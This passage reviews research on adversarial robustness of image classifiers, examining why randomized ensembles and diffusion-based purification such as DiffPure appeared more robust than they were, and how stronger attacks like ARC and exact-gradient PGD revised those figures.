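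On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, the mixture kept 55% accuracy, against 42% for adversarial training alone. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.8, accuracy was 53% against 35%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 83% to 80%. The evaluation followed the advice of the time. It computed expectation over transformation (EOT) exactly, used 100 iterations (five times as many as in training), and checked that the attack had converged.

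A rough calculation would have cast doubt on the 55%. Consider an attacker who fools $h_1$ on every image where that is possible and fools $h_2$ on the rest. If $h_1$ resists on 42% of images and $h_2$ on none, the system answers correctly at most 20% of the time on the other 58% of images and 80% of the time on the 42%. That makes

$$0.58\times0.2+0.42\times0.8\approx45\% .$$

This assumes that $h_1$ was as robust as the baseline and that $h_2$ had no robustness. The second assumption is safe, since the $h_2$ networks in later copies of the defence had robust accuracy between 0% and 0.13%. Attacking the two networks separately, without a method designed for mixtures, should therefore have lowered accuracy to about 10 points below the published figure.

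### An example with two classifiers

Two linear classifiers, A and B, show how an attack on the exact average can fail. Each has a weight vector of length 1 and classifies the input $x$ correctly, with its boundary 0.8 away. The attacker may move $x$ by a distance of 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm. The directions from $x$ to the two boundaries, $u_A$ and $u_B$, are 120 degrees apart, and the system picks A or B with equal probability. After a perturbation $\delta$, the margins by which A and B are still correct are

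$$m_A=0.8-u_A\cdot\delta,\qquad m_B=0.8-u_B\cdot\delta,$$

and a negative margin means a wrong answer. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

| Perturbation | Margin of A | Margin of B | Mean loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 100% |
| Full step in the average direction | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 100% |
| Full step straight towards A's boundary | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.520 | 50% |

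A step in the average direction makes an angle of 60 degrees with each of the two directions, so it covers only $\cos 60^\circ=0.5$ of the way towards each boundary and fools neither classifier. Yet it has the highest mean loss of any allowed perturbation, while those that fool a classifier reach at most about 0.551. PGD on the mean loss therefore ends at this point from almost any start, giving a measured accuracy of 100% when the true value is 50%. More steps or restarts make it more certain to end there.

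The mean loss is misleading because it does not change abruptly when a margin crosses zero. Moving from the successful step to the harmless one lowers the loss on A by only 0.244, although A goes from wrong to right, and raises the loss on B by 0.313, although B is right at both steps. The mean loss therefore rises while the attack gets weaker, so it is not consistent in the sense used by Tramèr and colleagues.

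Mixing helps here. A and B each have 0% robust accuracy on this input when used alone, because the attacker can always reach the decision boundary. To fool both, a single perturbation would have to move at least 0.8 in each of the directions $u_A$ and $u_B$, so its dot product with $u_A+u_B$ would have to be at least 1.6. Since $u_A+u_B$ has length 1, the largest dot product the attacker's budget allows is 1. No allowed perturbation fools both classifiers, so the mixture is right half the time.

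The 100% figure would be correct for a defence that averaged the two scores instead of picking one. Its boundary would be 1.6 away, too far for any allowed perturbation to reach.

### The inconsistency theorem

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that this confusion with an averaged classifier is general, at least for linear classifiers with two classes. If classifier $i$ has weights $w_i$ and the system uses it with probability $\alpha_i$, the gradient of the expected loss is

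$$-y\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i,\qquad 0<\lambda_i<1,$$

where $y$ is the label, $-1$ or $+1$, and $\lambda_i$ is larger the less confident classifier $i$ is in the right answer. This is the direction PGD would take against one linear classifier with weights $\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$. At every step the attack is really aimed at that auxiliary classifier, which the system may never use.

They call an attack algorithm consistent if, whenever all the classifiers get the clean input right and some allowed perturbation fools at least one of them, the algorithm finds such a perturbation. (Consistency in the sense used above is a property of the loss, not of the algorithm.) They prove that adaptive PGD, meaning PGD on the expected loss, is inconsistent.

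The proof is a single counterexample. It uses two classifiers with opposite weights, $w$ and $-w$, whose boundaries are the same distance from the input, and an attack budget of twice that distance. If the attack starts at a point equally far from both boundaries, the two gradients cancel exactly and PGD never moves, although a step in either direction would fool one of the classifiers. The proof depends on this starting point, since from almost any other point PGD would move towards the nearer boundary and succeed. The 120-degree example is worse for adaptive PGD because the attack fails there wherever it starts.

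### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's replacement, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), deals with the classifiers one at a time and judges each change by the system's actual expected accuracy. For linear classifiers it works like this:

1. Start with $\delta=0$ and put the classifiers in order, the one the system uses most often first.
2. For classifier $i$, compute the distance $\zeta$ from the clean input to its boundary and the unit direction $g$ of the shortest path there.
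3. Add $\beta g$ to the current $\delta$ and rescale the result to the full budget $\epsilon$. If the boundary is within the budget, set
$$\beta=\frac{\epsilon\,d}{\epsilon-\zeta}+\rho,$$
where $d$ is the distance from the current point $x+\delta$ to the boundary and $\rho$ is a small constant. This $\beta$ is large enough for the new perturbation to fool classifier $i$, whatever $\delta$ was before.
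4. Compute the expected accuracy at the new point, and keep the new perturbation if accuracy has not risen.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next classifier.

In the example, ARC first takes a full step towards A's boundary, and accuracy drops to 50%. For B, the current point is 1.3 from the boundary, so $\beta=1.3/0.2+0.05=6.55$. The rescaled perturbation covers 0.99 of the distance in B's direction and fools B, but A is now correct again, so accuracy stays at 50%, which is the true value.

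A neural network has curved boundaries, so ARC approximates each network by a linear function around the current image. With ten classes there are nine rival labels, and ARC targets the one whose approximate boundary is closest. It repeats the whole pass, 20 times in the CIFAR-10 tests, and returns the image to the allowed range each time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers with two classes, but they have no such proof for neural networks. Consistency also guarantees only that the attack fools at least one classifier, not that it fools as many as possible.

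### Results under ARC

They trained their own models with boosted adversarial training on four datasets. The table gives robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The networks are ResNet-18s for ImageNet and ResNet-20s for the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | $h_1$ alone, PGD | $h_1$ alone, ARC | Mixture, adaptive PGD | Mixture, ARC |
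|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the mixture appeared to be 15 points better than adversarial training, but under ARC it was 5 points worse. Part of that 5-point gap arises because the mixture was attacked with ARC and the single network with PGD, and ARC is slightly stronger than PGD even against a single network. When ARC is used against both, the mixture is 1.7 points worse than $h_1$ alone. Results were similar for four other architectures on CIFAR-10, with drops of 14 to 15 points when ARC replaced adaptive PGD.

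Random starts and restarts did not strengthen adaptive PGD. The attack left 61.1% accuracy without them, 62.8% with a random start, and 62.95% with the best of ten restarts. The best restart was the one with the highest expected loss, but as in the two-classifier example, a perturbation with a higher loss can fool fewer classifiers. Averaging the networks' raw scores instead of their losses made little or no difference. Even plain PGD against $h_1$ alone did better than any of the adaptive versions when the system used $h_1$ for at least 80% of its answers.

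Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of choosing each classifier. Under adaptive PGD, accuracy was highest when the system used $h_1$ about 90% of the time, but under ARC it was highest when the system always used $h_1$.

ARC's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy, as the SVHN row shows. There, $h_1$ resists ARC on 49% of images and $h_2$ on none. If $h_1$ is chosen 90% of the time, an attacker who fools $h_1$ where possible and $h_2$ elsewhere leaves at most about 49% accuracy. ARC left 52%, so it must have missed some perturbations that work.

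That can happen if the two boundaries in the example are 0.6 away instead of 0.8 and the directions are at right angles. A step halfway between the directions moves the image 0.71 towards each boundary, which is enough to fool both classifiers. The true accuracy is therefore 0%, and adaptive PGD finds that step. One pass of ARC fools A, then moves so far towards B's boundary that A classifies the image correctly again, leaving accuracy at 50%. ARC's repeated version may avoid this, but an evaluator would do better to run both attacks and keep the more damaging perturbation for each image. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) argues that an attack on a mixture should have two properties, effectiveness and maximality, and that no existing attack has both. It proposes the lattice climber attack, whose guarantees again cover only linear classifiers with two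 classes.

### Sampling from an ensemble trained for diversity

A system can also draw at random from networks trained as a fixed ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag used three public ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE. These seem ideal for sampling because each resists about 87% of the adversarial examples made against another, though none of those made against itself.

When each of the three networks was equally likely to be chosen and the perturbation budget was 8/255, accuracy was 43.4% under adaptive PGD, close to that of an adversarially trained ResNet-20, but only 14.9% under ARC. If no perturbation had fooled more than one network, accuracy would have been about 67%. An accuracy of 14.9% means that an average of about 0.45 of the three networks classified each perturbed image correctly, so most images have adversarial examples that fool at least two networks, despite the low transfer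 of adversarial examples between them.

Networks that are robust individually behave differently. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained several ResNet-20s from different random starts, each with about 62% robust accuracy in the $\ell_2$ norm, and sampled from them with equal probability. Robust accuracy rose modestly under both attacks as they added networks, with only a small gap between the two attacks' results, but the improvement took many networks.

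### When mixing helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers beats both. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their adversarial risks, meaning one minus robust accuracy. Let $s$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same perturbation. With even odds, the risk of the mixture is

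$$\tfrac12\,(e_1+e_2-s).$$

The formula follows from considering each input separately. If the attacker can fool only one classifier, the attack works half the time and the input adds 1 to $e_1+e_2$. If one perturbation fools both, the attack always works and the input adds 2. If the attacker can fool either classifier but no single perturbation fools both, the attack works half the time but the input still adds 2, so the formula subtracts 1.

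Choosing between the two classifiers at random is better than always using the more robust one if and only if $s>|e_1-e_2|$, and even odds are then the only optimal choice. Otherwise, the defender can do no better than always using the more robust classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about the classifiers and holds for any closed and bounded set of perturbations, but it assumes that the attacker always finds the most damaging perturbation.

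Boosted adversarial training does badly by this standard. Its $h_2$ has a risk of 1, and at Pinot and colleagues' own figure of 42% robust accuracy, $h_1$ has a risk of 0.58. Mixing helps only if $s$ exceeds 0.42. Since $s$ can't exceed 0.58, the share of images on which $h_1$ fails, nearly three quarters of those images would need to have no adversarial example that fools both classifiers. Even then, the best mixture would choose each classifier half the time, not split them 80 to 20. No pair with these risks can be more than 50% accurate under the best attack, whatever the odds, so the claimed 55% was impossible.

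For $M$ classifiers with risks $e_1\le\dots\le e_M$, the risk of any mixture lies between

$$\min_{k}\frac{e_k}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad e_M .$$

The upper limit guarantees that a mixture is never less robust than its worst member, whereas averaging scores gives no such guarantee. The lower limit allows large gains in principle. Five networks, each with 42% robust accuracy, could reach 88% as a mixture, but only if no perturbation fooled more than one of them.

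Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method, BARRE. It adversarially trains one network and copies its weights to start the next, which it trains on adversarial examples made against the whole mixture, including the new network. This is the main difference from boosted adversarial training, which never attacked $h_2$ and so left it defenceless. Every few rounds, BARRE also recomputes the probability of choosing each network. It attacks the training images, counts how often each network fails, moves probability away from those that fail more often, and repeats. This procedure converges to the best probabilities, again assuming a perfect attack.

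They tested CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ARC, using five networks per mixture, or four for ResNet-18:

| Defence | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 41.99% | 46.22% | 48.72% |
| Mixture of such networks with different random starts | 45.77% | 49.57% | 51.43% |
| Mixture trained with BARRE | 47.35% | 49.91% | 52.13% |

Unlike the gains of 2020, these gains were measured with an attack designed for mixtures, though the same people designed the attack and the defence. Between 70% and 90% of the improvement comes from just training several networks and sampling from them, and BARRE adds at most 1.6 points. The 47% for five ResNet-20s is far below the theoretical limit of 88%, so adversarially trained networks evidently share most of their adversarial examples.

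The more practical benefit of a randomised ensemble is speed, because it runs only one network per query. With four networks, it needs a quarter of the computation of a fixed ensemble, although it still has to store all four. At that size, BARRE came within about 0.1 points of fixed ensembles trained with MRBoost, a method designed for averaging.

### Whether a deterministic classifier can do as well

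All these comparisons are between a mixture and its own members. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) also compared mixtures with deterministic classifiers outside the ensemble. For any randomised classifier on a two-class problem, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust.

The argument is short. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers $+1$, and for each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 consider the deterministic rule that answers $+1$ whenever $p(x)>t$. On an input whose label is $-1$, the attacker's best chance of success against the randomised classifier is

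$$\max_{\delta}\,p(x+\delta)=\int_0^1\mathbf 1\Big[\max_{\delta}\,p(x+\delta)>t\Big]\,dt .$$

The right-hand side is the attacker's success against the threshold rules, averaged over all $t$. The same holds for inputs labelled $+1$. The randomised classifier's risk is therefore the average of the risks of these deterministic rules, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the randomised classifier's.

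For a randomised ensemble, each threshold rule is a weighted vote of all the members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the matching deterministic classifiers for randomised ensembles and for noise in the input or the weights. The result assumes two classes, an attacker who faces no penalty, and a defender who can use the vote. If the defender can run only one of the trained networks per query, sampling can still be the best option.

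Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, had argued for randomisation with an example that also shows its limits. Half the data lie at 0 with the label $-1$, and a quarter each at $-1$ and $+1$ with the label $+1$. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier outputs $+1$ only to the left of $-0.5$, and another only to the right of $0.5$. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, but an even mixture has a risk of 3/4, because only one of the two classifiers misclassifies a point moved away from 0. A classifier that always outputs $-1$ has a risk of 1/2, lower than the mixture's, because no attack can change its output. The threshold rule gives this constant classifier for any $t$ of at least one half.

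This is consistent with the theorem that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier, because that theorem needs the attacker to incur a penalty $\lambda$ for each attempt. Suppose an attack works on the mixture half the time. The attacker incurs the penalty whether or not the attack works, so its average gain is $1/2-\lambda$. Against the threshold rules, the same attack works for half of the values of $t$ and gains $1-\lambda$ there. For the other values, the attacker can see that the attack won't work and doesn't try it, so the average gain is $1/2-\lambda/2$. The mixture does better because the attacker incurs the penalty even on attempts that fail, and this advantage disappears when $\lambda=0$.

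Meunier and colleagues also analysed the game without the penalty, allowing both sides to randomise. They showed that if the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition, the value of the game is the same whichever side commits first. Once the defender has fixed a mixture, one well-chosen perturbation per input is as good for the attacker as any random choice, so an evaluator can look for a single perturbation per image.

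*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) presents a more applied version of the game, which takes a finite list of existing attacks and defences and finds the best mixture of defences by linear programming. The solution is optimal only against the attacks on the list. For boosted adversarial training, with adaptive PGD as the strongest attack listed, this method would have given the wrong probabilities for choosing each classifier.

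With more than two classes, randomisation can improve robust accuracy even when the attacker faces no penalty. Take three inputs with three different labels, placed so that any two of them have overlapping allowed ranges but no point lies in all three. A deterministic classifier has to choose one of two labels in each overlap, so it can be robust on at most one of the three inputs, and its robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A randomised classifier that picks either label with equal probability in each overlap is right at least half the time on every input, so its robust accuracy is 1/2.

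Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study this case for discrete data distributions, and conclude that randomisation can play a crucial role when there are many classes. It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. The advantage in the example requires the allowed ranges of inputs from different classes to overlap, but researchers choose the budget so that a permitted change should not alter what a picture shows. If the ranges don't overlap, some deterministic classifier is right on every permitted image, so sampling can help only because the networks people manage to train are much worse than that classifier.

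### Fixing the random draws in advance

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give a recipe for turning a randomised classifier into a deterministic one. The defender makes $t$ random draws once, keeps them for good, and answers every query by a majority vote over the $t$ resulting classifiers. Suppose the number $N$ of permitted images around each input is finite. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/2 and any small $\delta_0$, the theorem sets

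$$t=\frac{100}{\gamma^2}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta_0}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta_0$ over the draws, the adversarial risk of the vote is then at most $\delta_0$ plus the share of inputs on which the attacker can make the randomised classifier err with probability at least $1/2-\gamma$.

Voting helps on inputs where the classifier gives the right answer clearly more than half the time under every perturbation. If a classifier is right 70% of the time on each input under the worst perturbation, voting would make it right nearly always. On an input where the attacker can push the chance of an error above one half, the vote tends to be wrong every time. The theorem gives no guarantee for the even mixture of A and B, because the attacker can force an error rate of exactly one half.

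It also requires an impractical number of draws. A CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions at a budget of 8/255, a number whose natural logarithm is about 8,700. With $\gamma=0.1$, the formula gives roughly 87 million classifiers in the vote.

Ahmadi and colleagues started from a defence by Dong and Xu that replaces some of a network's filters with random ones. They trained 11 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with its own fixed set of random filters. A majority vote of these networks was 63.0% accurate under PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws from the original defence. They trained each network for its own filters, which the theorem does not cover, so the small gain may come from having 11 separately trained networks rather than from fixing the draws.

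Both figures also need a stronger test. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 67.0% for the fixed draws and 65.9% for the fresh ones, higher than under PGD or even the one-step FGSM. AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD and should reduce accuracy more than either, so it probably wasn't working properly against a majority vote, which has no useful gradient.

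## Cleaning images with a diffusion model: randomness combined with costly gradients

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a defence that uses such a model to clean images before classifying them. Like the image transformations of 2018, DiffPure is random and changes only the input, but unlike quilting it is differentiable from end to end, so in principle an attacker can compute an exact gradient. That gradient passes through a large network a hundred times, and the first tests used approximations that needed less computation. These approximations made DiffPure look about 25 points more robust than later tests did.

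### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure treats the attacker's perturbation as noise that it can remove along with other noise. It first adds Gaussian noise to the input $x$,

$$x_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\varepsilon ,$$

and then removes noise in $T$ small steps:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big)+\sigma_t z_t .$$

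The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current image. The $\alpha_t$ are fixed numbers just below 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the first $t$ of them. Both $\varepsilon$ and the $z_t$ are fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much noise each step adds. An ordinary classifier then labels $x_0$. DiffPure solves a nearly identical continuous-time version of these equations. For CIFAR-10, with the attacker limited to changes of 8/255, $T$ is 100. With the usual settings, the initial noise has a standard deviation of about 40 colour levels, five times the attacker's limit.

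Randomness enters at the start and again at every step, so cleaning one CIFAR-10 image uses about 310,000 random numbers.

The amount of noise has to be balanced, because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases the object. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images steadily closer to that of clean ones. But the theorem covers only the noisy images and doesn't guarantee that an image returns to its original class. They also give an upper bound on the distance between the cleaned image and the original, but that bound is always at least as large as the perturbation.

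*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that cleaning CIFAR-10 images with DiffPure increased their average Euclidean distance to the clean photograph from 1.08 to 3.64. Whatever robustness DiffPure has therefore does not come from restoring the original picture.

### Why the gradient is expensive

By the chain rule, the derivative of the cleaned image with respect to the input is

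$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x}=J_1J_2\cdots J_T\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T},\qquad J_t=\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}.$$

To apply $J_t$, the attacker needs the network's internal activations from step $t$. Standard software keeps the activations of every step in memory until the backward pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps on a 40-gigabyte graphics card (*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2023).

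Most earlier tests of such defences had avoided the problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), treating the whole cleaning process as the identity function. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA combined with expectation over transformation (EOT). For a stronger test, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation from the cleaned image back to the noisy one, recomputing the intermediate images and the gradient along the way. Memory use is constant because the intermediate images don't have to be stored. But the gradient is accurate only if the recomputed images closely match those from the original run, since otherwise the derivatives are taken at the wrong points.

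### The original claim

The main test used AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, 20 EOT draws per step and 512 CIFAR-10 images. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 71.29% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 without extra data had about 65%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 kept 40.93%, three percentage points more than the best adversarially trained ResNet-50. DiffPure therefore appeared to beat adversarial training without changing the classifier.

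When Nie and colleagues removed the noise from the denoising steps and kept only the noise added at the start, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness makes the defence more robust, but it could equally mean that the random steps made the gradient harder to compute.

### The surrogate process

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a shorter chain of denoising steps. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can build a surrogate with 20 steps instead of 100, compute its gradient directly and use that gradient to attack the real defence. Like the adjoint method's gradient, the surrogate's only approximates that of the real defence, but it is the exact gradient of a similar process.

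These are the successive tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the two classifiers kept apart because the figures are not interchangeable:

| Test and gradient | Attack steps | EOT draws | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack, adjoint | default | 20 | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD, adjoint | 200 | 20 | 74.38% | – |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack, surrogate | 100 | 20 | 63.60% | 66.06% |
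| Lee and Kim, PGD, surrogate | 200 | 20 | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Chen and co-workers (2023), exact | too few steps or draws | too few steps or draws | – | 53.52% |
| Li and colleagues (2024), PGD, exact | 200 | 20 | – | 45.83% |

Lee and Kim changed both the gradient and the attack, and neither change would have been enough alone. On the WideResNet-28-10, PGD with adjoint gradients was weaker than the original test, and AutoAttack with surrogate gradients lowered accuracy by only 7 points, while both changes together lowered it by 24. AutoAttack had also been weaker than PGD against random transformations.

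The surrogate has to be close to the real process. Lee and Kim's attack lowered accuracy to 46.84% with a 20-step surrogate, 50.12% with a 10-step one and 62.93% with a 4-step one.

### Why a wrong gradient makes a defence look strong

Suppose that all pixel values matter equally and an approximate gradient gives PGD the right sign for 75% of them. Each step then raises the loss by half as much as it could, because the wrong quarter of the changes cancels an equal number of right ones. At 50%, the steps don't raise the loss at all, so the image keeps its correct label and the evaluation counts it as robust, even if an adversarial example exists nearby. Averaging over more EOT draws reduces random errors in the gradient, but not an error that is the same on every draw.

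Lee and Kim found worse cases than DiffPure. One was SODEF, a non-diffusion defence that adds a block intended to pull the classifier's features towards stable points. Under AutoAttack, the classifier had 53.69% accuracy without the block. With the block, accuracy appeared to be 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but it was 49.28% with exact gradients. The adjoint method had therefore hidden that the block made the classifier less robust.

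Another defence, GDMP, guides the diffusion model so that the cleaned image stays similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with two measures of similarity:

| Guidance | Clean images | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

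Under BPDA, the three versions looked almost equally robust. The stronger attack showed that guidance removes most of the robustness. This makes sense because guidance keeps the output close to the input, which under attack is the adversarial example. A designer relying on BPDA would have chosen the structural similarity version for its clean accuracy, even though it was the least robust.

### Exact gradients by recomputation

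Gradient checkpointing computes the exact gradient while keeping the network's activations for only one step in memory at a time. The forward pass stores the small intermediate images and the random draws, but discards the activations. The backward pass works from the final step to the first. At each step, it reruns the network on the stored image to recreate the activations, computes that step's part of the gradient, and discards the activations again. The network therefore has to run a second time at every step.

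*DiffAttack* (2023) describes a similar technique that works through the chain in segments, and reports much stronger attacks than two methods that only query the model. Chen and co-workers also applied checkpointing to DiffPure in 2023. Although their gradient was exact, they measured 53.52% accuracy under attack, higher than the 51.13% Lee and Kim measured with the same classifier. In *ADBM* (2024), Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the higher figure to too few attack steps or EOT draws. They used exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 draws, and accuracy fell to 45.83%.

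With 200 attack steps, 20 draws and 100 denoising steps, the exact test runs the diffusion network 400,000 times per image, or about 205 million times for 512 images. Lee and Kim estimated that a test of the same length with only 30 denoising steps in the gradient would take nearly ten days on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 100 steps would take over a month, not counting the recomputation that checkpointing adds.

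The amount of computation required also limits the precision of the results. A sample of 512 images has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the fall from 71% to 51%, but it may explain part of the further fall to 46%.

Li and colleagues checked whether a longer attack would reduce accuracy further. With 40 draws instead of 20, accuracy was 45.64%, and with 400 steps instead of 200 it was 46.16%. The attack had stopped improving, but that doesn't prove the remaining images have no adversarial examples. Standard EOT also levelled off against Sitawarin and colleagues' defence on Imagenette, but a better attack then lowered accuracy much further. Li and colleagues used ordinary PGD, so a better attack may well exist here too.

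### What the long chain and the random draws add

The number of denoising steps had little effect on robustness. Li and colleagues repeated their test with DDIM, a way of running the diffusion model that adds no noise after the start. Accuracy under attack was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one, and clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The other 99 steps therefore made DiffPure slow to run and test without making it harder to fool. Researchers studying this kind of defence can use the one-step version, for which exact gradients take little compute.

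The same experiment also shows how much the noise in the denoising steps helps, a question that Nie and colleagues' deterministic test left open. With exact gradients, the noise added less than 5 points (45.83% against 41.21%), whereas they had measured a gain of 31 points.

Both versions keep the noise at the start, and its effect is harder to judge. Liu and Wei found that changing the random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the cleaned image as changing the input within a range typical of attacks. When they fixed the draws, cleaning shrank a cloud of nearby inputs from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24. They argue that this compression produces genuine robustness, because the classifier receives a smaller difference than the attacker put in. They attribute the rest of the apparent robustness to gradient masking that EOT does not remove, because the attack's direction poorly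 matches the best direction under any particular draw.

They cite a test by Liu and co-workers that controlled the randomness and brought DiffPure's accuracy down to 16.8%. The attacker in that test knows the random draws, which a white-box attacker doesn't, so hiding them could add at most about 29 points of accuracy, the gap between 16.8% and 45.83%. Some images may have no single perturbation that works on most draws, so the gap isn't all masking by definition, contrary to what Liu and Wei's account implies. Nobody has shown how much of the gap is real protection and how much comes from perturbations that PGD failed to find.

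### Later defences and the attacks behind their figures

After their re-test, Lee and Kim proposed their own defence, which cleans each image eight times with increasing amounts of noise and combines ten such runs. They reported 55.82% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, 9 points above DiffPure. One run takes 470 denoising steps, but the most damaging of the six surrogates they tried had only seven steps. Shortening the surrogate for DiffPure from 20 steps to 4 had raised measured accuracy by 16 points, so 55.82% is probably well above the true value. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, also object that Lee and Kim reused the attack that had broken DiffPure instead of designing one for the new defence.

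Räber and colleagues left diffusion models out of their main experiments as "prohibitively expensive to evaluate at scale". They instead studied learned image compression, which cleans an image by encoding and rebuilding it, and found that models which fill in realistic detail are harder to attack. On ImageNet at 8/255, a ResNet-50 behind one such model kept 21.10% accuracy, against 12.20% with the realism turned down. These models are deterministic, so the result does not depend on averaging over random draws. But the attacks took only 10 steps by default, and Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 100, so both figures could fall with longer attacks.

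Testing standards have also varied between papers. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) tested its defence, DiffAP, using PGD with 5 EOT draws per step, a quarter of the number in the two main re-tests of DiffPure. Li and colleagues used the full 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step to test ADBM, a diffusion model that they retrained to turn noisy adversarial images into clean ones. ADBM used only five denoising steps, which made exact gradients practical to compute. It scored 47.7% at 8/255, against 42.2% for DiffPure with the same number of denoising steps. However, they used the attack they had prepared for DiffPure, so the gain still needs to be tested with an attack designed for ADBM.

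In *NADD* (January 2026), Nguyen, Ta and colleagues proposed a defence that adds much more noise than DiffPure and uses a correction to keep the result near the input. They claim a record 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack. The defence needs 29 denoising steps and about one second per image, compared with 620 steps and 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's. The shorter chain also makes it practical for evaluators to compute exact gradients.

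The record itself is less convincing, partly because DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD with the same kind of gradient. Nguyen and colleagues say that their defence doesn't rely on gradient masking, yet they expect the extra noise to help by "deceiving white-box attacks", which fairly describes gradient masking. An independent test using PGD with exact gradients and many random draws would be stronger evidence than another AutoAttack score.

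### How diffusion purification compares with adversarial training

Defenders can fairly reply that about 46% accuracy remains after the strongest of these tests, where the bare classifier would have almost none. They also point out that a diffusion model needs no retraining of the classifier and isn't tied to one kind of perturbation. Li and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 under three norms, including $\ell_1$, the sum of all the changes:

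| Defence, with WideResNet-70-16 | Clean images | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_1$, 12 | $\ell_2$, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure, five steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The adversarially trained network was trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. It is 23 points ahead of ADBM for that norm but far behind for the other two. This supports the claim that diffusion purification protects more evenly across kinds of attack, though the comparison somewhat favours purification. Li and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network with AutoAttack, which works well on ordinary networks, but attacked the purifiers with PGD and EOT, which may still miss many adversarial examples.

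Even within a single norm, the choice of attack can reverse the ranking of purification and adversarial training. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found purification ahead under AutoAttack but adversarial training ahead under PGD with EOT. Since any successful attack counts, a fair comparison uses each method's lowest accuracy across attacks. For the WideResNet-28-10 in Lee and Kim's tests, that was 63.38% for adversarial training and 46.84% for DiffPure.

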